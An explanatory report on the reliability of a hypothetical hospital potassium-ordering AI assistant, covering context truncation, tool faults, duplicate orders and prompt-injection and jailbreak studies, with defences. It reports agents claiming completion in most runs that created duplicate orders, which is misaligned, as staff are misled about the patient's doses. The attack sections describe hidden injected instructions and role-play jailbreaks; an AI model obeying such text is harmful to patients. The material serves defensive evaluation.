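Suppose the potassium assistant's model accepts up to 16,000 tokens. The software fills this space in a fixed order: 1,000 tokens of instructions, 3,000 of protocol, 1,000 of recent results and current drugs, and then the patient's notes, newest first. An engineer halves the limit to 8,000 so that the server can handle more requests at once. This leaves 3,000 tokens for notes, and the software drops any older notes that don't fit, without warning.

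One patient has been on the ward for two weeks and has 7,000 tokens of notes. Only the oldest note, written at admission, mentions his severe kidney disease. Before the change, the assistant would have read that note and called a doctor, as the protocol requires. Now it reads the potassium level of 3.2 but not the admission note, so it orders the standard dose. Its explanation quotes the result and the protocol correctly, so a busy pharmacist has little reason to question it.

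If the software kept the end of the input instead of the beginning, it would drop the first 4,000 tokens for this patient, including the instructions and the protocol, but keep all the notes.

The dropped notes would make no difference for most patients. Suppose that in 40 of every 1,000 low results, those notes contain the only mention of kidney disease. Overall accuracy would fall by at most four percentage points, but all the new errors would affect patients with kidney disease.

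A few lines of ordinary code could prevent this. The software can count the tokens before it sends them and, if the record doesn't fit, alert the nurse instead of placing an order. Somebody would still have to decide on the patient's dose.

### Countermeasures and their gaps

A hospital can ask its supplier for a dated version of the model, or run its own copy. This prevents planned updates from arriving unannounced, but it would not have prevented Anthropic's routing fault or the change to the input limit, since neither altered the model. Palacios and colleagues warn that a hosted model can change while its identifier stays the same, so they reported their test dates along with the exact identifiers.

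A record of the system's configuration should list every setting that could change a decision, including the input limit, the template, the compression format and the date of the index. Software can compare this record with the live system each morning. Incomplete records are common even in research. Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models*, cite a review of 18 papers that used OpenAI models and shared their materials. Only five had shared enough for anyone to run the study, and none of the original results could be fully reproduced. Even with a complete record, the comparison shows only whether a setting has changed. If a threshold of 5.3 was approved but is the wrong value, the comparison will not detect the error.

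**Known cases.** Before each change goes live, the hospital can run a regression test, which is a small set of cases with agreed answers. Fifty short, invented cases would all fit within 8,000 tokens, so they would not reveal that the limit had been halved. Fifty real cases chosen at random from past low results would have an 87 per cent chance of including at least one affected patient. Even then, one or two extra errors could pass for ordinary variation in the total, so the tester should compare the old and new decisions case by case. It is more efficient to add a case designed with a very long record that mentions kidney disease only at the end.

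The hospital also has to run the test cases when it has changed nothing itself, because its supplier may have changed something. But small sets of cases often miss rare faults. When 0.8 per cent of Anthropic's requests were going to the wrong servers, there was only a one-in-three chance that 50 separate test requests would have included a misrouted one. Anthropic now plans to run its quality tests continuously on the live service.

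The test cases also need a fixed version. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) describes how the developers of MedCalc-Bench, a test of medical calculations, kept revising its contents, so scores from different releases are hard to compare. When a hospital corrects an answer in its own test set, it should rerun the old configuration before judging the new one.

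**Staged release and rollback.** The hospital can introduce a change on one ward first and restore the previous configuration if something goes wrong. On a ward with 20 low results a week, the halved limit would have a 56 per cent chance of affecting at least one patient in the first week, and somebody would still have to recognise the order as wrong. On a short-stay ward, the fault might never occur because patients' notes are too brief to trigger it.

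Rollback works only if the old configuration is still available and the hospital restores all of it. If the hospital restores last month's instructions but keeps this month's index, it creates a combination that nobody has tested. Rollback also can't undo a dose that a patient has already received, so the hospital needs to log which configuration produced each order and use that log to find the patients it should check.

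## Faults in the tools and records the system depends on

Even when configured correctly, the potassium assistant depends on the laboratory's server, the patient record, the pharmacy's software and, if the hospital rents its model, a connection to the supplier. Any of these can be slow, unavailable or wrong. Fault tolerance is the ability to avoid failure despite such faults.

### What can follow a fault

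Suppose the laboratory's server times out when the assistant requests a potassium result. The assistant recovers if it asks again ten seconds later, receives 3.2 and orders the dose. It provides a reduced service if it still can't get the result but drafts an order for a nurse to complete after phoning the laboratory. It stops safely if it orders nothing and tells the nurse why. It fails silently if it uses yesterday's value or treats the missing result as normal, and nobody receives a warning.

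Knorr, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents in Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR)*, warn that a search with one malformed parameter can return an empty list without any error message. If an AI assistant makes this mistake when searching for kidney disease, it gets the same reply as it would for a patient with healthy kidneys. A hospital could catch this by running the same search every morning on a test patient whose record contains kidney disease.

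### Timeouts, retries, redundancy and fallbacks

A timeout is a limit on how long software waits for a reply. If the laboratory's server usually answers in two seconds but takes 20 when busy, software with a five-second timeout will treat the busy server as broken. A longer timeout avoids this, but the nurse waits longer when the server is down.

Whether a retry helps depends on how long the fault lasts. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes transient faults, which clear up by themselves, from intermittent faults, which come and go, and permanent faults, which last until somebody repairs them. If each attempt has an independent one-in-ten chance of hitting a transient fault, three attempts will all fail only once in 1,000 times. If the server is down for the afternoon, retries will keep failing until it is back up.

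Redundancy means having a spare. A server that is down 1 per cent of the time is unavailable for about 88 hours a year. Two such servers that fail independently are both down for less than an hour a year. But if both rely on one network cable that is broken 0.5 per cent of the time, the ward still loses service for about 44 hours a year. Similarly, a second copy of the same language model protects against a crash, but it will probably make the same mistakes as the first.

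A fallback is a different, usually simpler, way to do the job. If the rented model is unavailable, the hospital might switch to a smaller model on its own server, which is a new configuration and needs its own tests. During a long outage, the ward needs a procedure that doesn't use the broken part, in which a nurse phones the laboratory and a doctor follows a printed protocol and writes the order by hand. If the AI service itself is down, the assistant can't warn anyone, so separate software has to detect low results still awaiting a decision.

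The end of an outage creates new risks. Delayed results arrive together, and the assistant should act only on the newest one for each patient. The server may also file the assistant's queued orders after a doctor has ordered the same dose by hand.

### The fault-robustness ratio

Rabanser and colleagues measure fault tolerance by running the same tasks with and without injected faults. Their fault-robustness ratio is the accuracy ratio already used for reworded cases, but it compares accuracy with faults (Acc_fault) and without them (Acc_0), and it can't exceed 1:

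R_fault = min(Acc_fault / Acc_0, 1)

An assistant that gets 80 of 100 orders right normally and 76 right under faults scores 0.95. The score is capped at 1, so a system that does better under faults gets no extra credit.

The ratio doesn't measure how well the system performed without faults. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 long tasks based on real consultations between doctors, with no injected faults. The best model, GPT-5.5, completed 46 per cent of the tasks on a single run and 28 per cent on all three runs. If faults caused no further failures, its ratio would be 1, even though it would still fail more than half the tasks on a single run.

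The ratio also counts a safe stop and a silent failure as the same loss, although only the first warns the nurse.

### The MedToolFault benchmark

Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) separate these outcomes in *MedToolFault and MedGuard* by checking the patient record as well as the answer. They adapted MedAgentBench, which originally never carried out an agent's orders, so that orders changed a test record. Removing duplicates left 300 tasks, and they kept 255, from 88 groups of patients, for the test. Sixty of the 255 required a change to the record.

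They then planned six classes of fault. The table gives an example of each class for the potassium assistant, and the number of test runs in each class under each way of running the agent.

| Fault class | Example | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Interface drift | The server no longer accepts the search field "patient" and now calls it "subject" | 152 |
| Transient failure | The server briefly replies that it is unavailable | 255 |
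| Stale or incomplete evidence | The reply contains yesterday's 3.1 instead of today's 4.8 | 71 |
| Patient mismatch | The 3.1 belongs to the patient in the next bed | 104 |
| Provenance conflict | A provisional result says 3.1, but the final one says 4.1 | 104 |
| Ambiguous write | An order times out, and the server may or may not have filed it | 120 |

In 279 of the 806 runs, about a third, the results were stale, mismatched or conflicting, and no error message appeared. A careful agent could still have found the correct result through a documented search.

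A run counts as a safe success only if the answer is correct, the record contains every required change, and the agent made no forbidden change. Forbidden changes include duplicate or unnecessary orders and orders with the wrong content or for the wrong patient. Zhan and colleagues call a record with a forbidden change an unsafe state. An omitted order makes the run a failure but does not by itself make the record unsafe.

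The study tested eight small open models, the largest with 14 billion parameters. One ran both with and without a step-by-step reasoning mode, making nine configurations. Depending on the configuration, agents failed in 32.2 to 67.8 per cent of runs with a planned fault, counting only tasks that the same configuration had solved without faults. These percentages include runs where the agent never made the affected call, so the failure rate among agents that met a fault could be higher.

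The table shows safe success on all the tasks. The ratio is calculated from the published percentages. The last column covers only the tasks each configuration could solve without faults, and gives the gain from MedGuard, a software layer that Zhan and colleagues placed between the agent and its tools.

| Configuration | No faults (%) | Faults (%) | Ratio | Faults, with wrapper (%) | Gain on solvable tasks (points) |
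|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 87.8 | 44.8 | 0.51 | 88.6 | 46.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 73.3 | 51.2 | 0.70 | 75.9 | 20.4 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 70.2 | 47.5 | 0.68 | 75.6 | 21.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 59.2 | 37.5 | 0.63 | 46.0 | 15.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, no reasoning | 52.9 | 22.8 | 0.43 | 43.4 | 44.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.1 | 29.5 | 0.63 | 52.6 | 41.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 40.0 | 25.3 | 0.63 | 32.6 | 13.7 |
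| Phi-4-mini | 23.5 | 6.7 | 0.29 | 14.1 | 32.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.3 | 7.6 | 0.57 | 13.5 | 20.2 |

Qwen3-8B with reasoning did far better than the other models in tests without faults, but worse than two of them in tests with faults. A hospital that tested only without faults would have chosen it.

### What the MedGuard wrapper checks

The MedGuard wrapper, unrelated to the MedGuard benchmark of exam-style questions, inspects every tool call. When the agent requests a result, the wrapper fetches it from the authoritative source and collects every page of the reply. It checks that each result belongs to the right patient and test, and discards provisional values. If the server has renamed a search field, the wrapper looks up the new name and repairs the request. If a request fails briefly, the wrapper retries it a limited number of times. The wrapper has no access to the correct answers.

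All nine configurations did better with the wrapper on the tasks they could solve without faults. Five did better with both faults and the wrapper than with neither, so the wrapper probably corrects some ordinary mistakes too. The difference was 2.6 to 5.5 points for Qwen3.5, Ministral and Qwen2.5-7B, but less than one point for Llama and for Qwen3-8B with reasoning.

In a follow-up with four models, Zhan and colleagues gave agents a written checklist for verifying patients, results and orders. For three of the models, the checklist was much less effective than the wrapper. Qwen3.5's success rate under faults was 53.8 per cent with neither, 51.2 per cent with the checklist and 71.8 per cent with the wrapper. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 70.0, 69.4 and 92.2 per cent. The checklist added about 11 points for Ministral, and the wrapper added 30. Llama showed no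 clear benefit from the wrapper over the checklist.

The team also removed parts of the wrapper to see which mattered. Success fell by 6.5 to 15.6 points in the three stronger models without the checks on results, and by 4.8 to 7.4 points without the checks on orders. Removing the retries and the interface repairs made no clear difference.

The wrapper's benefit for transient failures may come partly from how the team injected them. The wrapper makes a preliminary call, which could absorb the fault before the agent makes its real request. When the team injected the fault into the real request instead, GPT-OSS did 2.75 points worse with the wrapper than without it.

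### More successes and more unsafe records

In the 202 fault runs that required a change to the record, the wrapper cut the number of unsafe states from 67 to 5 for Gemma, from 73 to 48 for Ministral and from 36 to 13 for Qwen3.5. But it increased the number from 125 to 174 for Llama and from 22 to 71 for Phi. The number also rose for Qwen2.5-14B and for Qwen3-8B with reasoning, which had the largest gain in safe success of any configuration.

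The wrapper was a poor trade-off for the two weakest models, Llama and Phi. The published percentages imply that it gave Llama about 48 more safe successes and Phi about 60 more, while each model produced 49 more unsafe records. A likely reason is that errors had previously stopped these models before they wrote anything, and once the wrapper cleared the errors, they went on to write orders that were often wrong. A hospital should therefore not expect a wrapper to make a weak model safe.

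In a further set of tasks that used outside patient data, however, the wrapper reduced Qwen3.5's unsafe states from 12 to zero but also reduced its successes under faults from 481 to 297 out of 732. The wrapper had replaced the server's detailed error messages with a general notice that verification had failed. Without the details, the model kept sending the same invalid request and never placed the order. Counting only unsafe states would have made this result look like an improvement.

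### An order whose reply is lost

Suppose the assistant orders 20 millimoles of potassium and the request times out. The order may never have reached the server, or the server may have filed it and the confirmation was lost. The assistant receives the same error message in both cases.

| What happened | Potassium ordered if the assistant resends | Potassium ordered if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| The server filed the order | 40 millimoles | 20 millimoles |
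| The order never arrived | 20 millimoles | None |

If the assistant always resends the order, it doubles the dose when only the confirmation was lost, and if it never resends, the patient gets nothing when the order itself was lost. Reasoning more carefully about the error message can't help, because the message doesn't show which was lost.

After a timeout, the MedGuard wrapper uses the patient record to check whether the server filed the order. It counts the matching orders in the record before sending and again after the timeout. If there is exactly one new order, the wrapper treats the order as filed and doesn't resend. If there is none, it resends once. If there are several, or the second count fails, the wrapper leaves the outcome unresolved, and on a ward somebody should then look at the record.

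The wrapper worked well under the conditions it was built for. In the 60 runs per configuration where the server had filed the order and only the reply was missing, no configuration with the wrapper created a duplicate order. Qwen3-8B with reasoning created five without the wrapper, and 51 when the software simply retried every timeout. Llama and Phi created none even without the wrapper, because they seldom completed the task, so the absence of duplicates doesn't show that the orders were right.

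The check is reliable only if nobody else is ordering at the same moment. If the assistant's order never arrived but a nurse entered the same dose during those few seconds, the wrapper would count her order as the assistant's. The patient would still get one dose, unless the nurse then cancelled her order, believing the assistant had already placed one. When Zhan and colleagues added a second writer, GPT-OSS succeeded in 60 of 120 runs with the wrapper and 3 without it.

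The wrapper also assumes that a filed order appears in the record immediately. When the team briefly hid the filed order from the second count, all four models they tested with the wrapper failed in all 60 runs. The wrapper found no new order, and its rule in that case is to send the order again.

### Orders that arrive late

The hardest case is an order that is still on its way when the assistant checks. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves that checking alone can't solve it. Suppose an order has timed out on each of two wards. The first ward's order is lost, but the second's is in a queue and will reach the record in an hour. Until then, every check on either ward finds no order. An assistant that guarantees the patient a dose within, say, ten minutes must resend the order on the first ward. It can't tell the two situations apart, so it must also resend on the second, where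 the patient will end up with two orders.

The proof no longer applies if the hospital knows the longest time an order can spend in transit. The assistant can then wait that long, plus any delay before a filed order becomes visible, and check once. If orders arrive within 90 seconds and the record takes another 120 to show them, the assistant should check 210 seconds after sending the order.

Li tested nine models on simulated services such as billing, email and support tickets, none of them clinical. When only the confirmation was missing, the six frontier models, which included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, nearly always checked before resending and created duplicates in 0.5 per cent of runs. When the request was still in transit, they created duplicates in 56 per cent of runs. Astra's rate was the lowest, at 25 per cent, and Claude Opus 5.5's was 68 per cent. Every run in which an agent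 waited at least a minute and then resent the request produced a duplicate. Nearly all of these agents had waited for the documented delay in the record but hadn't allowed for the request's time in transit.

Letting models check past requests can lead to more duplicates. When the service offered no way to look up past requests, frontier models asked a human operator in 87 per cent of runs, and 13 per cent of runs ended with a duplicate. When models could look them up, they relied on the results, and between 28 and 31 per cent of runs ended with a duplicate. A protective software layer described as checking before any retry had a similar effect on GPT-6 Sol. The model asked a human in 3 per cent of late-arrival runs instead of 12, and its duplicates rose from 50 to 71 per cent.

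Agents also reported the task as completed in 90 per cent of the runs where they created a duplicate. A nurse relying on the assistant's summary would have had no reason to look for a second dose.

### Giving each order a number

An old remedy for duplicate orders is the idempotency key, a unique number that the assistant attaches to an order and reuses if it has to resend. The server carries out only one order per number, so resending does not duplicate the order, even if the first copy is still in transit. In Li's late-arrival tests, agents that reused the original key resent requests 432 times without creating a duplicate.

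When Li made keys available on every service, the combined duplicate rate of four models on late requests fell from 61 to 9 per cent. Waiting worked less well unless the delay was short and known. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting up to an hour still left duplicates in 16 per cent of runs. An hour's wait might be acceptable for a routine potassium dose, but not for an urgent drug.

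The remaining duplicates mostly came from agents that had sent the first request without a key. A few invented a new key for the second attempt, but a key prevents duplicates only if both attempts use the same one. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) found that a label could be enough to keep a model from reusing the valid key. GPT-5.6 Luna reused it in 39 of 40 decisions when the instructions described a second, useless key as an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when they called it a "Candidate recovery key". Two other versions of GPT-5.6, Sol and Terra, reused the valid key every time. Ordinary code can attach the key and keep it unchanged, so a hospital need not leave this to the model.

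Keys work only if the server supports them, so a hospital has to check with the supplier of its ordering software as well as the supplier of the model. It should also find out whether its connecting software resends requests automatically. In Li's tests, automatic retries hidden from the model cut the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once, from 72 to 50 per cent.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

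Rabanser and colleagues found that most of their 15 models scored near the maximum for fault robustness. The models in MedToolFault kept only 29 to 70 per cent of their normal performance, and those in the study by Iannillo and colleagues kept about 40 per cent.

Iannillo and colleagues injected faults into the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. To choose a realistic mix of faults, they collected 57,240 discussions of problems and code changes from 1,774 open-source tool projects and had a language model classify the failures described in them. They ran 25 non-medical tasks on two open OpenAI models, with 20 and 120 billion parameters, using three agent frameworks. The faults lowered an AI judge's average score for task completion from 8.08 out of 10 to 3.23. But 88 to 97 per cent of the runs with faults finished normally, depending on the model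 and framework, so most of the damage was in the content of the answers.

| | Rabanser and colleagues | MedToolFault | Iannillo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults | Mostly brief, and often cleared by automatic retries | One planned fault in each run | 91% permanent |
| Wrong data without an error message | None that looked complete and valid | About 35% of faults | About 19% of faults |
| How often faults occurred | In 20% of calls, or about 2% after automatic retries | Whenever agents made the affected call | In 88% of runs |
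| Models | 15 from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic | Eight small open models | Two open models |
| Scoring | Correct answer or final database | Answer, required changes and forbidden changes | AI judge, 0 to 10 |

These studies tested very different kinds of faults. Rabanser and colleagues mostly injected faults that a retry would clear. In the study by Iannillo and colleagues, only 9 of the 1,905 faults that occurred were transient or intermittent. This mix overstates how often permanent faults occur in practice, because people report a tool that stays broken more often than one that fails for a second. When a tool is permanently broken, the best an agent can do may be to say so, which would probably earn few points for completing the task. Part of the fall in the score therefore reflects work that no agent could have done.

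In most of MedToolFault, the right result remained within reach, so the weakness of the models must explain part of the loss. Even if the worst configuration had failed on every fault without an error message, it would also have had to fail on roughly half of the others to reach 67.8 per cent. Using a larger model may not be enough to fix this, since Iannillo and colleagues found no sign that the larger of their two models kept more of its normal performance. However, their estimate is too uncertain to rule out a modest benefit, and both models came from the same family.

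Li's study shows that stronger models don't remove the problem either. Under the same scoring, the same frontier models handled a missing confirmation almost perfectly but created duplicates in more than half of the runs with late requests, so the type of fault matters.

A score that measures only whether the work got done can also miss the damage completely. In one of Li's experiments, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 completed the required work in practically every run with a fault, but created duplicates in 20 and 23 per cent of those runs, respectively. A fault-robustness ratio based only on completion would be about 1. If a supplier quotes such a figure for a potassium assistant, the hospital needs to know whether a second dose would have counted as a failure, and whether the tests included late orders and results from the wrong patient.

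## Attacks through the text the system reads

To define an attack, a tester has to state who the attacker is, what they can reach and what they want. Security engineers call this a threat model. For example, a visitor at an unlocked terminal can add a line to a patient's notes but can't change the potassium assistant's instructions. A test against that visitor gives little evidence of how well the assistant would resist a dishonest engineer who can change both.

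Four kinds of attack work through text the model reads while in use. Corrupting its training data is a separate problem.

| Attack | Who acts | What they can reach | What they might want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | The user | Their own messages | An order that the hospital's instructions forbid |
| Indirect prompt injection | A third party | A document the system reads, or the user's device | A dose for a patient who doesn't need one |
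| Jailbreak | The user | Their own messages | Advice that the developer trained the model to refuse |
| False clinical statement | Anyone who can write in the record | One fact about the patient | A dose withheld because of an invented allergy |

In a prompt injection attack, the attacker places instructions where the model will read them, to make the model follow them. The text does not have to be visible to staff. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* lists invisible characters, file metadata and images among the possible hiding places.

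Researchers distinguish direct from indirect injection in different ways. *MPIB*, a benchmark of medical prompt injection (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026), classifies any attack in the user's message as direct. But if malicious software in the browser added the text, the user is a victim, and a rule against misusing the assistant would not have prevented the attack.

### Why injection works

Conventional software keeps commands and data apart. A program that compares a potassium result with 3.5 reads the number from a fixed field, so nothing in the nursing notes can change the comparison. The potassium assistant's software instead joins the instructions, protocol, results and notes into one sequence of tokens, and the model calculates each next token from all of them. Developers mark where the instructions end and train models to give the instructions priority. But the markers are also tokens,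 and the priority is a learned tendency that sometimes fails.

Medicine makes this harder because the assistant is supposed to act on much of what the notes recommend. If a kidney specialist has written that a patient should receive half the usual dose, the assistant should not ignore it. A false recommendation written in the same style looks just as legitimate. A false opinion could mislead even a model that disregarded every command in the notes.

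### Counting successful attacks

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the outcome the attacker wanted. Studies differ in what they count as a success, so their rates are often not comparable.

For the MedGuard benchmark, Yang and colleagues placed malicious text, such as promotion of a particular drug, before 100 exam questions and counted the correct answers. A low score can therefore reflect either vulnerability to the attacks or a lack of medical knowledge. Meditron-70B, a medical model, gets only 52 per cent of ordinary questions from the same exam collection right, so it would score about 0.52 even if no attack had any effect.

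Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *The Model Knows Better*, avoid this problem by counting only cases that the system gets right without an attack:

Targeted attack success rate = (right answers that change to the attacker's chosen answer) / (right answers without an attack)

If the potassium assistant gets 80 of 100 orders right, and an attack changes 20 of those 80 to the order the attacker wanted, the rate is 25 per cent.

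Neither measure accounts for harm. MPIB grades each answer from 0 to 4 for clinical harm and reports the share graded 2 or higher and the share graded 3 or higher. Lee, Jang and Choi found that lowering the first share did not always lower the second, so a defence can prevent many moderate failures and still leave the worst ones.

The MPIB rates have two other limitations. A language model grades the answers, and the benchmark counts an answer as harmful when the grade is unreadable. This happened in about 27 per cent of 8,515 gradings, so a harmless system could appear to fail about a quarter of the time. The indirect tests also start with the malicious document already given to the model, so they do not measure how often a search would find it.

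### The *JAMA Network Open* study

Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) ran the most widely reported test of medical prompt injection, in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*. They wrote 12 scenarios in which a patient describes a problem, asks for treatment and later asks whether the treatment is safe. In the attack arm, software added malicious text to the patient's request at the third of six turns. They adapted this text to the patient when it promoted less dangerous treatments, such as red ginseng for diabetes, and cited invented studies or guidelines when it promoted the most dangerous ones.

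The team ran each scenario three times on three small commercial models, for a total of 108 attacked conversations, and ran another 108 without an attack. An attack succeeded if the model gave the unsafe recommendation at turn 4. The team checked again at turn 6 whether the recommendation persisted.

| Model | Unsafe at turn 4 | Unsafe at turn 6 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36 of 36 | 30 of 36 |
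| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 36 of 36 | 31 of 36 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 30 of 36 | 14 of 36 |
| All three | 102 of 108 (94.4%) | 75 of 108 (69.4%) |

Only 4 of the 108 control conversations produced an unsafe recommendation at turn 4, so the attacks caused most of the failures. The persistence figures are less clear for opioids, which the models recommended at turn 6 in 18 of 36 attacked conversations but also in 10 of 36 controls. Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI chatbot vulnerability produces unsafe medical recommendations, Korean research team finds* (2026) overstated persistence when it reported a rate above 80 per cent for all three models, since the rate for Claude 3 Haiku was 39 per cent.

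The paper also appears to swap two of its harm categories. It reports success in 33 of 36 "extremely high-harm" conversations and 42 of 45 "high-harm" ones, but it lists five extremely high-harm scenarios, which would make 45 conversations, and four high-harm ones, which would make 36. Claude 3 Haiku's refusals fit the list better, since three concerned thalidomide in pregnancy and three concerned opioids for respiratory symptoms, which the list rates as high harm. The success rate for the most dangerous scenarios is therefore probably 93.3 per cent instead of the published 91.7, which hardly changes the conclusion.

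In October 2025 the team tested three models that were then among the most capable. The researchers simulated malicious browser code that added hidden instructions to a pregnant patient's first message, meant to make the model recommend thalidomide, which can cause severe birth defects. The attack succeeded in all five runs on GPT-5, all five on Gemini 2.5 Pro and four of five on Claude Sonnet 4.5. No model recommended thalidomide in the control runs.

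This shows that larger models could fail badly, but five runs of one scenario can't establish a rate. Even five successes in five runs are compatible with a true rate of about 48 per cent. More capable models have since replaced all three, and these results don't show whether the replacements do better.

The choice of attacker also limits what readers can conclude about defences from the follow-up. Malicious code that can rewrite a patient's message in the browser can often rewrite the reply on the screen too, so even a model that resisted every injection would not protect the patient from that attacker. A model's resistance to injection matters more when the attacker can alter only a document or a note.

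### Jailbreaks and medical disinformation

In a jailbreak, the user knows what they are asking for and tries to get around the model's refusal. For *CARES*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) wrote medical requests at four levels, from harmless to severely harmful. They then disguised the requests by asking indirectly, replacing words using a code, or setting the request in a role-play. The final benchmark contains about 18,000 prompts.

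Its Safety Score gives full marks for answering a harmless request or refusing a harmful one, and some credit for a cautious reply to a mildly or moderately harmful one. Across 26 models, scores ranged from 0.53 to 0.71. Disguising requests generally lowered the scores, and roundabout questions and role-play lowered them more than coded words did. The disguises also made models more likely to treat harmless requests as harmful.

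The score has a serious weakness. Chen and colleagues originally generated equal numbers of requests at each level. If the final set kept roughly that balance, a system that refused everything would score about 0.75 and beat all 26 models, despite being useless to patients. A hospital comparing chatbots should therefore ask separately how often each one answers harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones.

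Yang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards*, measured only the first kind of failure. They asked seven models to write statements supporting medical disinformation, with two references each. If a model refused, they repeated the request with a fictional setting, then with a role, then with the same role in a new conversation.

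| Outcome | Requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Produced without a jailbreak | 126 | 36% |
| Produced after a jailbreak | 174 | 50% |
| Refused every time | 50 | 14% |

DeepSeek-V3 complied with all 50 requests it received, and DeepSeek-R1 with 49. The most resistant set-up, a reasoning version of GPT-4o accessed through Microsoft's Copilot, complied with 35. Of the 600 references the models supplied, 336 did not exist and another 51 did not support the claim.

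The 350 requests repeated only 14 topics, one for each specialty, so they provide less evidence than 350 requests on different topics would. Some topics, such as whether coffee is bad for the heart, had no clear right answer, so a statement supporting the claim was not necessarily disinformation. The tests date from February and March 2025, but they are still relevant to a public chatbot that could help someone produce false health advice in bulk. They are less relevant to the potassium assistant, which does not need to write articles.

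### False details without instructions

A false statement can mislead a model even if it contains no instruction. In a 2025 study from Mount Sinai, researchers gave chatbots fictional cases with made-up medical terms. Without safeguards, the models repeated or elaborated on the false information in up to 83 per cent of cases, according to Medical Economics' *AI chatbots lack skepticism, repeat and expand on user-fed medical misinformation* (2025). Adding a one-sentence warning that the information might be inaccurate reduced the errors but did not eliminate them, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI chatbots spread medical misinformation, Mount Sinai finds*.

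A larger study tested 20 models with more than 3.4 million prompts. HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation* reports that some of the material came from real hospital discharge notes to which the researchers had added one false recommendation. According to Science-Based Medicine, the models were more likely to accept false claims written in a physician's voice. This is a particular problem for hospitals, where physicians write most of the recommendations a system reads.

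A made-up disease is easier to catch than a false fact about a patient, because the system can look up the disease and find nothing. No medical reference shows whether a particular patient took potassium tablets this morning.

### Filtering and separating untrusted text

Sakib and colleagues compared several defences on 591 medical exam questions. Each of their eight attacks added one passage to the patient record that supported a randomly chosen wrong answer. Two attacks used instructions to the model and six used persuasion. The systems tested included a single model and MDAgents, in which several copies of a model may discuss a case before deciding.

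Having copies of a model discuss each case, as in MDAgents, did not reliably make attacks less successful. With Qwen3.8-27B, a recent open model, attacks succeeded in 28.7 per cent of eligible cases against the single model and 26.8 per cent against MDAgents. With the older Llama-3.3-70B, discussion raised the success rate from 52.2 to 60.9 per cent. Every copy read the same false passage, so the copies tended to make the same mistake instead of correcting one another.

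The table shows how the defences affected MDAgents. "Accuracy" means accuracy without an attack, so a fall there is a cost of the defence.

| Defence | Qwen: attacks succeeded (%) | Qwen: accuracy (%) | Llama: attacks succeeded (%) | Llama: accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8 | 89.3 | 60.9 | 81.4 |
| Warning in the instructions | 18.7 | 90.5 | 61.1 | 78.8 |
| Task repeated after the record | 25.7 | 90.5 | 55.5 | 78.2 |
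| Markers around the record | 27.8 | 90.5 | 62.0 | 80.2 |
| PromptGuard 2, a detector | 18.7 | 89.3 | 36.3 | 81.4 |
| DataSentinel, a detector | 18.3 | 89.3 | 37.0 | 81.4 |
| PromptArmor, which removes suspect text | 15.0 | 90.7 | 23.9 | 80.4 |
| Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to resist | Not tested | Not tested | 54.7 | 61.9 |
| Judgments checked against findings | 3.7 | 89.0 | 7.4 | 81.2 |

Markers around untrusted text made no useful difference. Training a model to resist injection did little better and lowered ordinary accuracy by almost 20 points. The input filters helped more, but they mainly look for instructions. For MDAgents, the best existing defence stopped both attacks that gave instructions, but a note that attributed the wrong answer to a team of specialists still succeeded in 31 per cent of cases with Qwen and 44 per cent with Llama.

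When either of the two detectors flags a record, the system gives no answer. The table counts this as a stopped attack, but an attacker who wants a patient to miss a dose could trigger it by writing something suspicious in the record. Neither detector reduced accuracy on clean exam questions, but real nursing notes are full of legitimate instructions such as "hold tonight's dose", so a hospital would need to measure false alarms on its own notes.

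Sakib and colleagues' own defence was the most effective. They noticed that a model which had followed a false passage would reject it in 84 to 89 per cent of records when asked separately whether the patient's findings supported it. Their software therefore separates findings, such as symptoms and test results, from judgments, such as diagnoses and recommendations. If a judgment may have influenced the decision, a model checks the judgments against the findings. The software removes any that fail, and the system decides again.

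This defence worked less well on free-text advice. Across three set-ups tested on MPIB's indirect attacks, it reduced the share of harmful answers from 27–33 per cent to 12–20 per cent. Sakib and colleagues report that it also remained effective against attackers who knew about it or rewrote their text after seeing the answer.

A low success rate offers limited protection if an attacker can keep trying. Suppose each differently worded note has an independent 4 per cent chance of working. An attacker who tries 20 notes then has a 56 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, but the hospital still needs to limit repeated attempts and investigate any it detects.

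A hospital can sometimes keep untrusted text away from the model. *Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026) tested a clinical application in which a logged-in attacker could change the model's prompt by altering data sent by the browser. The redesigned version kept that data out of the prompt, which blocked this attack, but attackers could still use free-text fields in the patient record. The same defence for the potassium assistant would be to fetch the laboratory value directly from the record and never accept one quoted in a note.

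### Limits on actions and checks on output

Filters are meant to keep the model from being misled, and limits reduce the damage if it is. For example, ordinary code could reject any potassium order that exceeds the protocol's maximum, is for the wrong patient, or lacks a recent low potassium result. Text in the notes can't change these rules because the code doesn't read the notes.

Limits on orders can block unusual treatment that some patients need. If the code blocks every order above 40 millimoles, a doctor has to enter a justified larger order by hand. The limits also can't catch a dose that the assistant wrongly withholds, so the hospital needs a separate alert for low results that nobody has acted on, like the one it needs during an outage.

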